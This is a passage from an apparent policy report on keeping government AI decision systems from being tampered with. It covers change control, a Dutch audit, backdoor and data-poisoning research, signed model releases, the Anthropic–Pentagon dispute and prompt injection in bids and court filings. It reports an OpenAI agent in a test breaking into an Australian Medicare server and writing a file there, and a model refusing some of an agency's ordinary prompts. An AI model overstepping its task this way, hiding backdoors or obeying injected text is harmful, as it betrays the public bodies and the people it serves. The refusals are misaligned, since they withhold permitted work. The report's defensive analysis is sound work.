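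The Netherlands Enterprise Agency, which ran the scheme, submitted interim adjustments of the algorithm to the ministry. But it was one of the six organisations that did not know whether only the necessary staff could make changes. Even if a ministry approves every adjustment an agency submits, it can miss a change that an administrator makes alone.

A language model's standing instructions need this control as well, although they look like ordinary prose. Adding "treat a missing payslip as a sign of fraud" takes a few seconds and no programming skill, and it could affect every file the model summarises. The effect of a change in wording is also harder to predict than that of a change in a threshold, so the tester has to run old cases with the new wording and compare the results.

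On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company had a review process for such changes, but said that it "was circumvented in this incident" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reproduces the statement).

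This is xAI's own account, and blaming an unauthorised change is more comfortable than admitting to a deliberate decision. Engadget noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, making this its second such explanation in three months. If both explanations are true, whatever xAI did after February did not prevent a repeat.

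Gonzales, an editor at the technology site eWeek, lists three remedies that xAI announced: stricter review, round-the-clock monitoring, and publication of the instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Only stricter review could prevent an unauthorised change. Monitoring can reveal one sooner. Publication lets outsiders spot a suspicious instruction if the published text is the one in use. A fraud office could not publish all its settings, because applicants who know the exact threshold can try to stay below it, but it could give the full settings to an outside auditor.

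### What two-person approval costs and what it misses

Suppose an office makes 40 changes a month and a second reviewer spends 45 minutes on each. That takes 30 hours, most of a working week. Delays may be a bigger problem than the reviewer's time, since a ten-minute correction can wait two days while the only qualified reviewer is on leave, and the system may make wrong decisions in the meantime.

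The office can reduce this burden by requiring two approvers only for sensitive changes, such as those to thresholds, weights, exemptions, standing instructions, new models, access rights and logging. Automatic tests and a single approver may be enough for changes to page layout or the spelling in a letter. If ten of the 40 changes are sensitive, the second reviewer's work falls to seven and a half hours. The office has to settle the list of sensitive changes in advance, because otherwise someone who wants a change approved quickly will be tempted to call it routine.

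Small agencies may employ only one person who understands the model. They could borrow a reviewer from another agency to check that person's changes. Alternatively, a manager who cannot read the code could use the test results to decide whether to approve a change. This is a weaker check, but it would still show if most of the new flags came from one district.

A second approver may do little to stop a harmful change. Someone who has approved 200 harmless changes may not read the next one closely, just as a caseworker may stop questioning the system's scores. An administrator of the approval software may also be able to switch off the requirement for a second approver, so changing that setting should take two people.

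Requiring two people to approve a change also fails if they collude. If the allegations against the director and deputy director of Albania's AKSHI are true, a rule requiring both of their signatures would not have stopped them. An office can make collusion harder by drawing the second approver at random from a pool, so that the person making the change doesn't know in advance whom to persuade. A superior who manages the whole pool can still order everyone in it to approve the change. Choosing one approver from outside that superior's chain of command helps, but not against someone who commands both chains.

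### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Dutch audit is valuable because its auditors examined how organisations controlled access to working systems, as well as their policies. The Netherlands Court of Audit had developed the checklist with experts from inside and outside central government for its 2021 audit, *Understanding algorithms*. The questions on IT controls draw on ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard for information security, and on the Dutch government's own security baseline.

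To choose the nine algorithms, the auditors started with their 2021 inventory and added others from the national ombudsman, a research institute, press reports and their own colleagues. They looked for algorithms with a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of improper use. They wanted a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex techniques, and excluded pilots and systems no longer in use. Six of the nine failed, but the Algemene Rekenkamer warned against drawing conclusions about the government as a whole because it had deliberately looked for high-risk algorithms.

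Each organisation had to explain how it limited every risk on the checklist and supply documents to prove it. At least two auditors rated each measure as effective, partly effective or not effective, and the whole team then discussed the ratings. The organisations could respond and send more evidence. If a measure was ineffective, the auditors rated the remaining risk as high by default, but they could lower that rating if other measures or the context made up for the weakness. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any of the main elements.

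| Organisation | What its algorithm does | Met all basic requirements | Main shortcomings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps assess drivers' medical fitness | Yes | |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Yes | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments they may need to check | Yes | |
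| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Estimates the risk of applications for pandemic business support | No | IT controls |
| Benefits department | Helps assess applications for rent allowance | No | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | No | IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No | No bias checks or privacy assessment; IT controls |
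| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | No | Outsourcing without clear agreements; IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | No | Outsourcing without clear agreements; no privacy assessment; IT controls |

The three systems that passed were all technically simple, but so were four of the six that failed. Only the police system learned from data, and only the passport system recognised images. The audit is therefore mostly evidence about ordinary government IT, and the auditors wrote that they had seen the same weaknesses for years. An agency that has not controlled access to a table of rules is unlikely to control access to a model that replaces it.

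All six failing organisations did not clearly know whether only the necessary staff could access the data and the algorithm, or change the algorithm. The auditors did not report that anyone had tampered with the systems, but the exposure was large. The benefits department's system, which includes the rent allowance rules, calculated €15.8 billion a year for 5.7 million households, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament.

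Two of the organisations, the migration directorate and the identity office, had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms and could not tell whether anyone was controlling the risks. The identity office could not see how its algorithm worked or check whether the software still did what it was meant to do. Neither organisation could have completed the access list that a public body needs, because the supplier held the names.

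The auditors also found that organisations too often pointed to general IT controls when asked how they protected an algorithm. They considered this insufficient because an algorithm needs specific protection against changes to it and manipulation of its data. For example, a general control might show that every employee has a personal password without showing which employees can change the fraud threshold.

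The government at first let the six systems keep running. The state secretary for digitisation asked the departments to have their own information and privacy officers judge whether this was responsible, and she was satisfied with their answers. Several of the organisations disputed the findings, and the Netherlands Court of Audit called the reactions of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

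By October 2022, the police had begun to list further measures, and the migration directorate had promised an impact assessment while questioning why a simple search tool counted as high-risk. The Tweede Kamer also received a defence of the police: the auditors had rated 23 of the force's measures as fully effective, and the force had taken most of the others but not documented them well enough. This is a fair point about everyday practice, but it is less reassuring about manipulation, because an investigator needs the documents to find out who could have changed a system on a given day.

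The same answers showed that no government-wide baseline measurement of IT controls existed, although a common set of controls was mandatory and government auditors checked departments every year. In the 2022–2023 session, a member of the Tweede Kamer cited the six failures in a motion on access management.

The court returned to the subject in October 2024 with a survey of 70 organisations, which reported 433 AI systems they were using or had used, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, the report on that survey, was meant to give a first picture of how the government uses AI and did not retest the nine algorithms. The evidence that the six organisations improved is therefore largely their own assurances.

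### Getting in without an account

Even a perfect list of accounts leaves out people and programs that get in without an account. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI program that chooses its own steps to complete a task, broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's universal health insurance. The agent opened both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

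OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent got the Medicare server to run instructions it sent through the public reporting page. The agent needed no private account or password, according to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything.

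The portal publishes statistics and does not decide claims, so this was not manipulation of a government AI decision system. The test file still matters because it means an outsider could write to the server as well as read from it. OpenAI's description doesn't establish whether the agent could have altered the published figures or the settings.

Outsiders can also reach decision systems through entrances such as online application forms and connections to other agencies. The programs behind these entrances, like the people on the list, should have only the access they need. A program that receives housing benefit applications has to store them, but it doesn't need permission to write to the file that contains the fraud threshold. Without that permission, an intruder who takes control of the program can't change the threshold unless they find a second weakness.

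OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August while reviewing its agents' past activity. It notified Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A review of staff accounts during those 84 days would not have revealed the intrusion, because the agent had not used a staff account.

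## Verifying the data, the model and the supplier's updates

An intruder who can write to a government server might replace a model with an altered copy. The access records would show no unusual staff login, and the list of approved changes would look normal. A public body can most reliably discover the swap by comparing the model it is running with the one it approved. It needs similar checks for its data and for the updates its supplier sends.

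### Recording where the data came from

Suppose a benefits office trains its fraud model on 400,000 past claims, using incomes from the tax office. For each file it receives, the office should record:

- who sent it, when, and under what agreement
- the period it covers and the number of records
- what staff did to it afterwards, such as removing duplicates or relabelling old cases
- its hash on arrival and after each of those steps

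If the model later treats one district oddly, an investigator can trace its training data to a particular file and step. The tax office should send the hash by a different route from the file, so that someone who intercepts the file can't also replace the hash.

A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. If a tax clerk falsified 300 incomes before the export, the hashes will still match. To catch the false incomes, the office has to compare some of the records with independent evidence, such as employers' returns. A random sample of 1,000 records has about a 53% chance of including at least one of the 300, and a sample of 4,000 has about a 95% chance. Even then, a single false income looks like a typing error, so staff should find out where it came from before they correct it.

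The registers that the system uses for each new claim change all day, so one hash is not enough to verify them. The office can store a copy every night and check any differences between two nights' copies against the registry's list of authorised changes. If a household's income changed and the list has no matching entry, someone should ask why. Reference documents that a language model uses, such as the office's own guidance manual, change rarely, so the office can treat them like any other approved file.

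The Canadian and EU rules on this are general, and neither set prescribes hashes. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires departments to make sure the data a system uses and generates are traceable and protected. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that learn from data to manage how they collect the data and where the data come from, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*.

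### From the supplier's release to the running model

A model usually consists of several files, including the *weights* (the numbers the model learned in training), settings and the software that runs it. A supplier can list every file with its hash and sign the list with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone alters a file, its hash no longer matches the list, and if they alter the list too, the signature check fails.

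The office can then handle each release as follows:

1. Check the signature, using a public key that it obtained earlier by a separate route.
2. Test the release on a machine that makes no real decisions.
3. Approve those exact files through its normal procedure for changes, and store their hashes.
4. Recompute the hashes every time the system starts, and refuse to load files that don't match.
5. Keep that version until the office approves another, with automatic updates switched off.

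The fourth step has to happen before the software opens the files, because some file formats can contain code that runs when the file is opened. A team that cannot edit the model should hold the stored hashes.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the files, but not that the files are safe. An attacker inside the supplier's systems, or one of the supplier's own engineers, could alter the model before it is signed. The supplier would then sign the altered model, and the office's signature check would succeed.

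Fixing the version prevents a supplier from suddenly changing the model an office uses. Some suppliers offer a label such as "latest", which always points to their newest release, and an office that uses it has in effect approved every future version in advance. A dated version avoids this, but the office also misses corrections, and the supplier will eventually stop supporting the old version. The office will therefore have to update at some point and needs a good way to test new versions.

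The office can check a supplier's update as it would a new threshold, by comparing the results for past claims before and after the change. Two versions may have the same overall accuracy but treat individual claims differently, so staff should read the claims that only one version would flag for a fraud investigation. The office should decide beforehand how much change it will accept. It should also not share the test claims with the supplier, which could otherwise adjust a release to do well on them.

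Testing can also catch unintended problems. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using it at the time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found no indication that the agency suspected malice or even negligence, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. If the agency had first tested the model on a few hundred typical requests, it would probably have seen the refusals before staff relied on the model.

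### When the model runs on someone else's servers

An office can compute hashes only for files it can access. Many language models run on the supplier's servers, and the customer only sends text and receives answers over the internet.

| Where the model runs | What the public body can check itself | What it cannot check itself |
|---|---|---|
| Its own servers | The hash and signature of every file, at every start | What the supplier did during training |
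| A cloud company's servers, with files the public body installs | The same, if it controls the loading | Training, and what the cloud company's administrators do |
| The supplier's servers | The version name the supplier reports, and the answers to its own test cases | Training, which files are running, and which instructions and filters surround the model |

*Hardware attestation* can fill part of the gap in the last two rows. When the server starts, a protected part of its chip hashes the software and model files the server loads, then signs a report of the hashes with a built-in key. The customer's computer checks the signature with the chip maker's help, compares the hashes with those of the approved version, and sends the tenant's file only if they match. The signed report should also cover the encryption key for the connection. Otherwise, a supplier could present a report from an approved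 machine and answer from a different one.

Attestation works only if the customer knows the correct hashes. If the supplier provides them and nobody else has examined the files, the customer can confirm that the model hasn't changed but not what it is. An outside auditor who has inspected and tested the files can provide that information. The customer also has to trust the chip maker and insist that the attestation report cover standing instructions and filters, because a supplier can use these to change a model's answers a great deal without changing the weights.

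If a supplier offers no attestation, the office can send it the same test cases every week and look for changes. A changed answer is weak evidence of a new version, because a language model may answer the same question differently even if nobody has altered it. The office would have to repeat each question many times to tell a new version from ordinary variation. An auditor who visits the supplier can compare hashes directly, but only for the day of the visit. For decisions such as detention, these limits are a good reason to choose a model that the public body can install itself, even if it is somewhat less capable.

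### Why testing cannot rule out a backdoor

A fraud model with a backdoor might score every claim correctly except those that contain a certain odd phrase, which it always scores as safe. Suppose the phrase turns up by chance in one claim in 100,000. If the office tests the model on 5,000 past claims, it has about a 5% chance of coming across the phrase. It would need to test about 300,000 claims to raise that chance to 95%. If the attacker picks a phrase that no ordinary applicant would write, testing on past claims will never reveal it.

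Better test cases may not reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that a malicious trainer can add one to any machine learning model by using a digital signature scheme, which suppliers also use to sign releases. The altered model checks each input for a hidden valid signature. If there is one, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer; otherwise it answers as before. The attacker can produce such inputs at will with the secret key. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor, which is not feasible if the scheme is secure.

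An engineer who could inspect the model's internals might still notice the part that checks signatures. But for certain learning methods that transform the data using random numbers, the researchers built backdoors that even someone with the complete model and its training data cannot detect. The attacker can use the prescribed training method and data, and tamper only with the random numbers.

These proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions and concern models that sort inputs into categories. The result about full access covers only specific learning methods, so someone might still be able to find a backdoor in a particular language model. But it shows that a supplier could open its model and training data to an auditor and still hide a backdoor. For a small model, an agency can reduce this risk by training the model itself, or by having a second team repeat the training with random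 numbers that the supplier did not choose.

An attacker can also create a backdoor without access to the training process, by getting poisoned documents into the training data. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from 6 billion to 260 billion *tokens*, or pieces of text. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant across these sizes, so the poisoned share needed was about 43 times smaller for the largest dataset than for the smallest.

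Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. This matters to public bodies because fine-tuning is a common way to adapt a general model to their own cases. The pattern also makes sampling less useful as datasets grow. Suppose an attack needs 300 poisoned documents. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, an office must check about 4,000 documents out of 400,000, but about 40,000 out of four million, while the attacker's work stays the same. The experiments only covered models with up to 13 billion parameters, and they don't show that the same holds for a fraud model that learns from tables of numbers.

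Some tools search a model for signs of a backdoor. An office considering buying one should ask how often it misses a backdoor and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a tool detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Only about 15% of the models it flags will have a backdoor. A clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. But developers measure these rates on backdoors they know about, and an attacker who has the tool can keep adjusting a backdoor until the tool misses it.

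Testing is still worthwhile because it catches crude tampering and honest mistakes. But when an agency decides how much power to give a model, it should assume that the tests may have missed something.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15, the EU's main rule against tampering with high-risk systems, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Paragraph 5, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires a system to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

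These words clearly cover an outsider who breaks in through an online application form, but they fit insiders poorly. An administrator who changes a threshold at a manager's request has authorised access, is not obviously a third party, and doesn't need to exploit any vulnerability. A supplier that delivers an altered model through its usual update channel doesn't need to exploit one either.

The rest of the paragraph calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model err. It doesn't specify who the attacker is, so a regulator could argue that it covers a data scientist who poisons her own agency's data. The provider could reply that the list only explains the duty at the start of the paragraph, which covers only attacks by third parties. Until a court settles this, a public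 body should write protection against insiders into its own security rules.

Article 13, as reproduced by Eduverse, requires the provider's instructions to state the levels of accuracy and cybersecurity it tested for, any changes it planned in advance, and the maintenance the system needs, including software updates. A public body can compare each update with the planned changes and ask about anything that isn't among them. Article 9 requires the provider to test a system against predefined measures before it goes into use. But Articles 8 to 15 don't mention signed releases or give the deployer a right to test updates before they take effect, so the public body has to get both through its contract.

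### What to put in the contract

In the 2023 text of its directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires a department that uses proprietary software in a decision system to obtain and safeguard every released version. The department can then hash each version, compare an update with the previous one and, if a tenant appeals, rerun her claim on the version that scored it.

The government must also retain the right to access and test the system, and to let outside parties audit it, when access is necessary for a specific audit, investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case. Routine testing before each update is arguably not on that list, so a department that wants it should ask for it separately. The delivery rule is also hard to apply to language models that run only on the supplier's servers. The supplier may refuse to hand over the weights, and a department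 might then argue that the model is a service rather than a "software component". That reading would exclude the model from the rule, although it is the hardest part of the system to check.

For a system that seriously affects people, the contract should also provide for:

- dated versions, and several months' notice before the supplier withdraws one
- signed releases, with a hash for every file and for the standing instructions
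- testing by the public body before each update, on cases the supplier hasn't seen
- the names of other companies whose models or data the supplier builds on, and notice when these change
- a warning within a day if the supplier suspects that someone has stolen its signing key or entered its development systems
- a list of any uses the supplier forbids, and whether it enforces the ban only by contract or also through filters or training

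A small city may not be able to get these terms from a large supplier. It could buy jointly with other cities, or choose a model it can install on its own servers, so that fewer of these terms depend on the supplier's cooperation.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The last item on that list was the subject of two US court cases in 2026. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using a version of Claude for national security work since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded the right to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. In March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

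The government's case began with a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. According to a court filing quoted in Dawn's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says*, the company might do this if it felt its "red lines" were being crossed. Michael also pointed out that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation.

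In April, Anthropic told an appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude after deployment on classified military networks, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's summary of its evidence, Anthropic only delivers the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, it can't access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type. The deployed model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. This technical account came from Anthropic's own head of public sector, but the government did not rebut it.

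The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael had said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The department's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not its "true concern" and argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

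This was a better technical argument. A poisoned update would arrive through the proper channel with a valid signature, and the department's tests could miss it for the reasons Goldwasser and her co-authors gave. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates undetected, and found no basis for suspecting Anthropic in particular. It also noted that the government had not explained in its record why testing before deployment would be inadequate. On 27 August the court held that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

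The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached a different result under a different law. At its hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the "kill switch", because the department would still worry that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

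On 25 September the court upheld the department's decision by two to one. The California case had depended on a law about sabotage by an adversary. The law in the Washington case also covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that the motive doesn't matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude by training each new version, and wrote that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform functions the department considered necessary and authorised by contract.

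Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude a supplier that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. Her reading is closer to what engineers mean by tampering, since the customer knows about the limits before it buys. The majority's concern is closer to the risk that the system fails when someone needs it. A public body has to plan for both. Signatures and testing help against secret changes, but it also needs clear contract terms and a second supplier in case the first openly refuses a use.

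Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive.

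Neither court had evidence that Anthropic had ever switched off a deployed model. Agencies lost access because President Trump ordered them on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, the Treasury had removed the company's models by the end of the following week, and the Defense Department gave its own units up to 180 days. If a benefits office had depended on Claude to summarise claims, a week would have left it little time to test a replacement. Such an office needs a second model it has already tested, or enough caseworkers who can still read the files themselves.

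## Handling applications and documents written to mislead the system

An applicant can mislead a government AI decision system without a password or an accomplice, because the system reads whatever they submit. A bid, a benefit claim or a comment on a draft rule can lead the model to a wrong result even if the public body runs exactly the model it approved.

### False facts, tailoring and prompt injection

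Suppose a city wants a company to clean its schools. Bidders must have had at least three similar contracts in the past five years. The lowest price earns 70 points and higher prices earn proportionally fewer. Each hour of annual training per cleaner earns one point, up to 30. Three companies bid:

- Alder claims four similar contracts but has had only two. This is a false fact.
- Birch gives its cleaners 12 hours of proper training and adds 18 hours of online videos, because the criterion counts hours and nothing else. Everything in its bid is true, but Birch has tailored the bid to the criteria.
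- Cedar has put text in its file that an ordinary reader won't see and that tells any language model to recommend Cedar. This is prompt injection.

A city can catch a lie in an application by checking it against other evidence. An applicant who exploits a weak criterion without lying has arguably done nothing wrong, and the city may have to write a better criterion. Hidden text in a document matters only if a language model reads it.

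False facts may be more common than prompt injection, which gets the most attention. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* describes a May 2026 study of 196,682 CVs, about 1% of which contained hidden text meant for AI screening tools. Mondaq's *AI Prompt Injections* reports that in more than 90% of these cases the text consisted of invented skills, jobs and qualifications or copied job descriptions, not instructions, which leaves roughly one CV in 1,000 with a hidden instruction. These figures come from job applications and may not hold for bids on large contracts, where bidders have more to gain.

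### Why a language model can mistake a document for an instruction

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C on the website of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the database its command and the form's contents separately, so that it never treats the contents as a command.

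A language model does not keep instructions separate from the documents it reads. It receives the city's instructions and Cedar's bid as one sequence of tokens and predicts which token is likely to come next. A developer can make an attack harder by training the model to give priority to the city's instructions, or by putting markers around the bid. But the markers are tokens too, and the model may still follow an instruction placed between them.

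David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to distrust any product that claims to "stop" them. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) rejects the argument that a defence that works 99% of the time is good enough, because databases would not be safe if their protection against SQL injection failed 1% of the time. He is right about systems that an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 200 independent attempts give an attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A partial defence is still useful if a bidder can submit only once and the city has other ways to catch a wrong result.

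### How often attacks succeed

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a paper on drafting compliance documents, tested five models on artificial documents containing injected instructions. A procurement office might want a model to do similar drafting.

| Model | Average success rate of attacks |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.7% |
| Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
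| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |

Attempts to override Claude Sonnet 5's instructions never succeeded, and three other kinds of attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. At least one other kind must have succeeded much more often, because the average success rate was 10.7%.

The three models that did worst are the ones a public body could install on its own servers. This is awkward because such models are also the easiest to check for tampering. But all three are small, and larger models of this kind may do better. An agency should test the model it plans to use by injecting instructions into the kinds of documents it handles.

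Attacks succeeded less often in two tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. *INFUSE* (2026) found that an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded when a language model judged the results, and 15.4% when fixed rules did. The models tested included GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. Attacks also made models worse at their ordinary work. GPT-4o-mini's task completion score fell from 77.5% to 62.6%.

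*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it. The three tests used different attacks and definitions of success, so their success rates don't show which kind of system is safer.

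### Attempts to mislead Brazil's courts

In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, found a hidden instruction in a petition from a farm worker claiming overtime. The judge concluded that it was meant to weaken either the employer's defence or a draft judgment, if an AI system helped write one, according to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA*.

Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* reports that the courts' AI assistant, Galileu, raised an alert and blocked the text, which the judge then checked himself. The judge fined the worker's two lawyers 84,250 reais, a tenth of the value of the case, but did not blame the worker, who won part of his claim. The lawyers denied trying to manipulate the court and said they had wanted to protect their client from AI.

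A name on a document doesn't prove who put the hidden text there. The local bar association suspended both lawyers. It later lifted one lawyer's suspension because a technical check had not confirmed that she had touched the file, according to Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI*.

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) also opened an inquiry that month. The court's president said that specific instructions in its AI system, STJ Logos, prevented such tricks from working, according to GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026). The court also cited other layers of security. Both claims come from the court itself, and instructions alone would be a weak defence because the model processes them as text along with the petition.

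Bonin (2026) reports in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* that by November the STJ had scanned almost six million filings. The software flagged 116 of them, and staff confirmed hidden commands in 40, or about one in every 150,000 filings scanned. Nearly two-thirds of the flags were unconfirmed, so a court that automatically punished everyone its software flagged would probably punish many innocent people. The count also leaves out any hidden commands the scan missed.

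Public bodies can submit hidden commands too. *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (Estado de Minas, 2026) reports that the STJ fined a municipality 10% of the value of its case because an appeal signed by the municipality's attorney contained one. The article promotes a detection tool, but it usefully notes that a lawyer can bring a hidden command into a document by reusing someone else's template or draft. None of these reports establishes that hidden text changed a court's decision, though a successful attempt would be the hardest to discover.

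### Separating reading from deciding

The city can reduce the risk by using the language model only to read the bids and using ordinary software to apply the rules. Several of the steps below appear in *Nota Técnica n. 2635739*, guidance that Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) issued to the courts in June 2026.

A separate program should convert each file to plain text containing only what an ordinary reader would see, and send only that text to the model. This keeps Cedar's hidden instruction from reaching the model. The CNJ advises courts to store any suspicious text they remove, along with its page number and the reason for removing it, so that a person can examine it.

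Cedar could still put an instruction in visible text on page 60 of an appendix. Requiring paper filings doesn't solve the problem either. A Connecticut court barred a man from filing online after finding hidden instructions in his filings, but he pointed out that faint text on paper could still end up in the court's scans, according to The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*.

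**The model can extract facts into fixed fields.** It returns only a price, a number of contracts and a number of training hours, each with the page that supports it. There is no field for Cedar's request for a recommendation, and the software rejects anything that isn't a plausible number. An instruction could still make the model enter 30 training hours instead of 18. A program can catch this by checking whether the number appears on the cited page, but it would miss the error if the page contained an unrelated 30. It is safer to have bidders type simple facts into a form, because the city then doesn't need a language model to find them.

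A short program in ordinary code should apply the criteria by calculating the points from the fields. The same fields always produce the same result, and text in a bid cannot change the formula. Someone inside the city could still alter the code, so it needs the same change control as any other setting.

**Verify facts against registers.** The program compares the contracts each bidder claims with the public register of contracts. This decides the tender:

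| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €450,000 | €500,000 | €525,000 |
| Similar contracts: claimed | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Similar contracts: in the register | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Training hours | 24 | 30 | 18 |
| Points without the register check | 94 | 93 | 78 |
| Points with it | Excluded | 100 | 84.7 |

Alder wins by a point without the register, but Birch wins when the city uses it, and the remaining scores rise because Birch's price is now the lowest. The city can't use a register to verify a promise about future training, so it should write the promised hours into the contract and reduce its payments if the company doesn't provide them. Registers can also be incomplete or contain corrupted data, so a bidder whose contract is missing needs a chance to prove that the contract exists.

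None of these steps affects Birch's videos. If the city had counted only proper training, Birch would have scored 82 and Cedar 84.7. The city can't fairly change the criterion after seeing the bids, so it should define training more carefully before the next tender to prevent this kind of tailoring.

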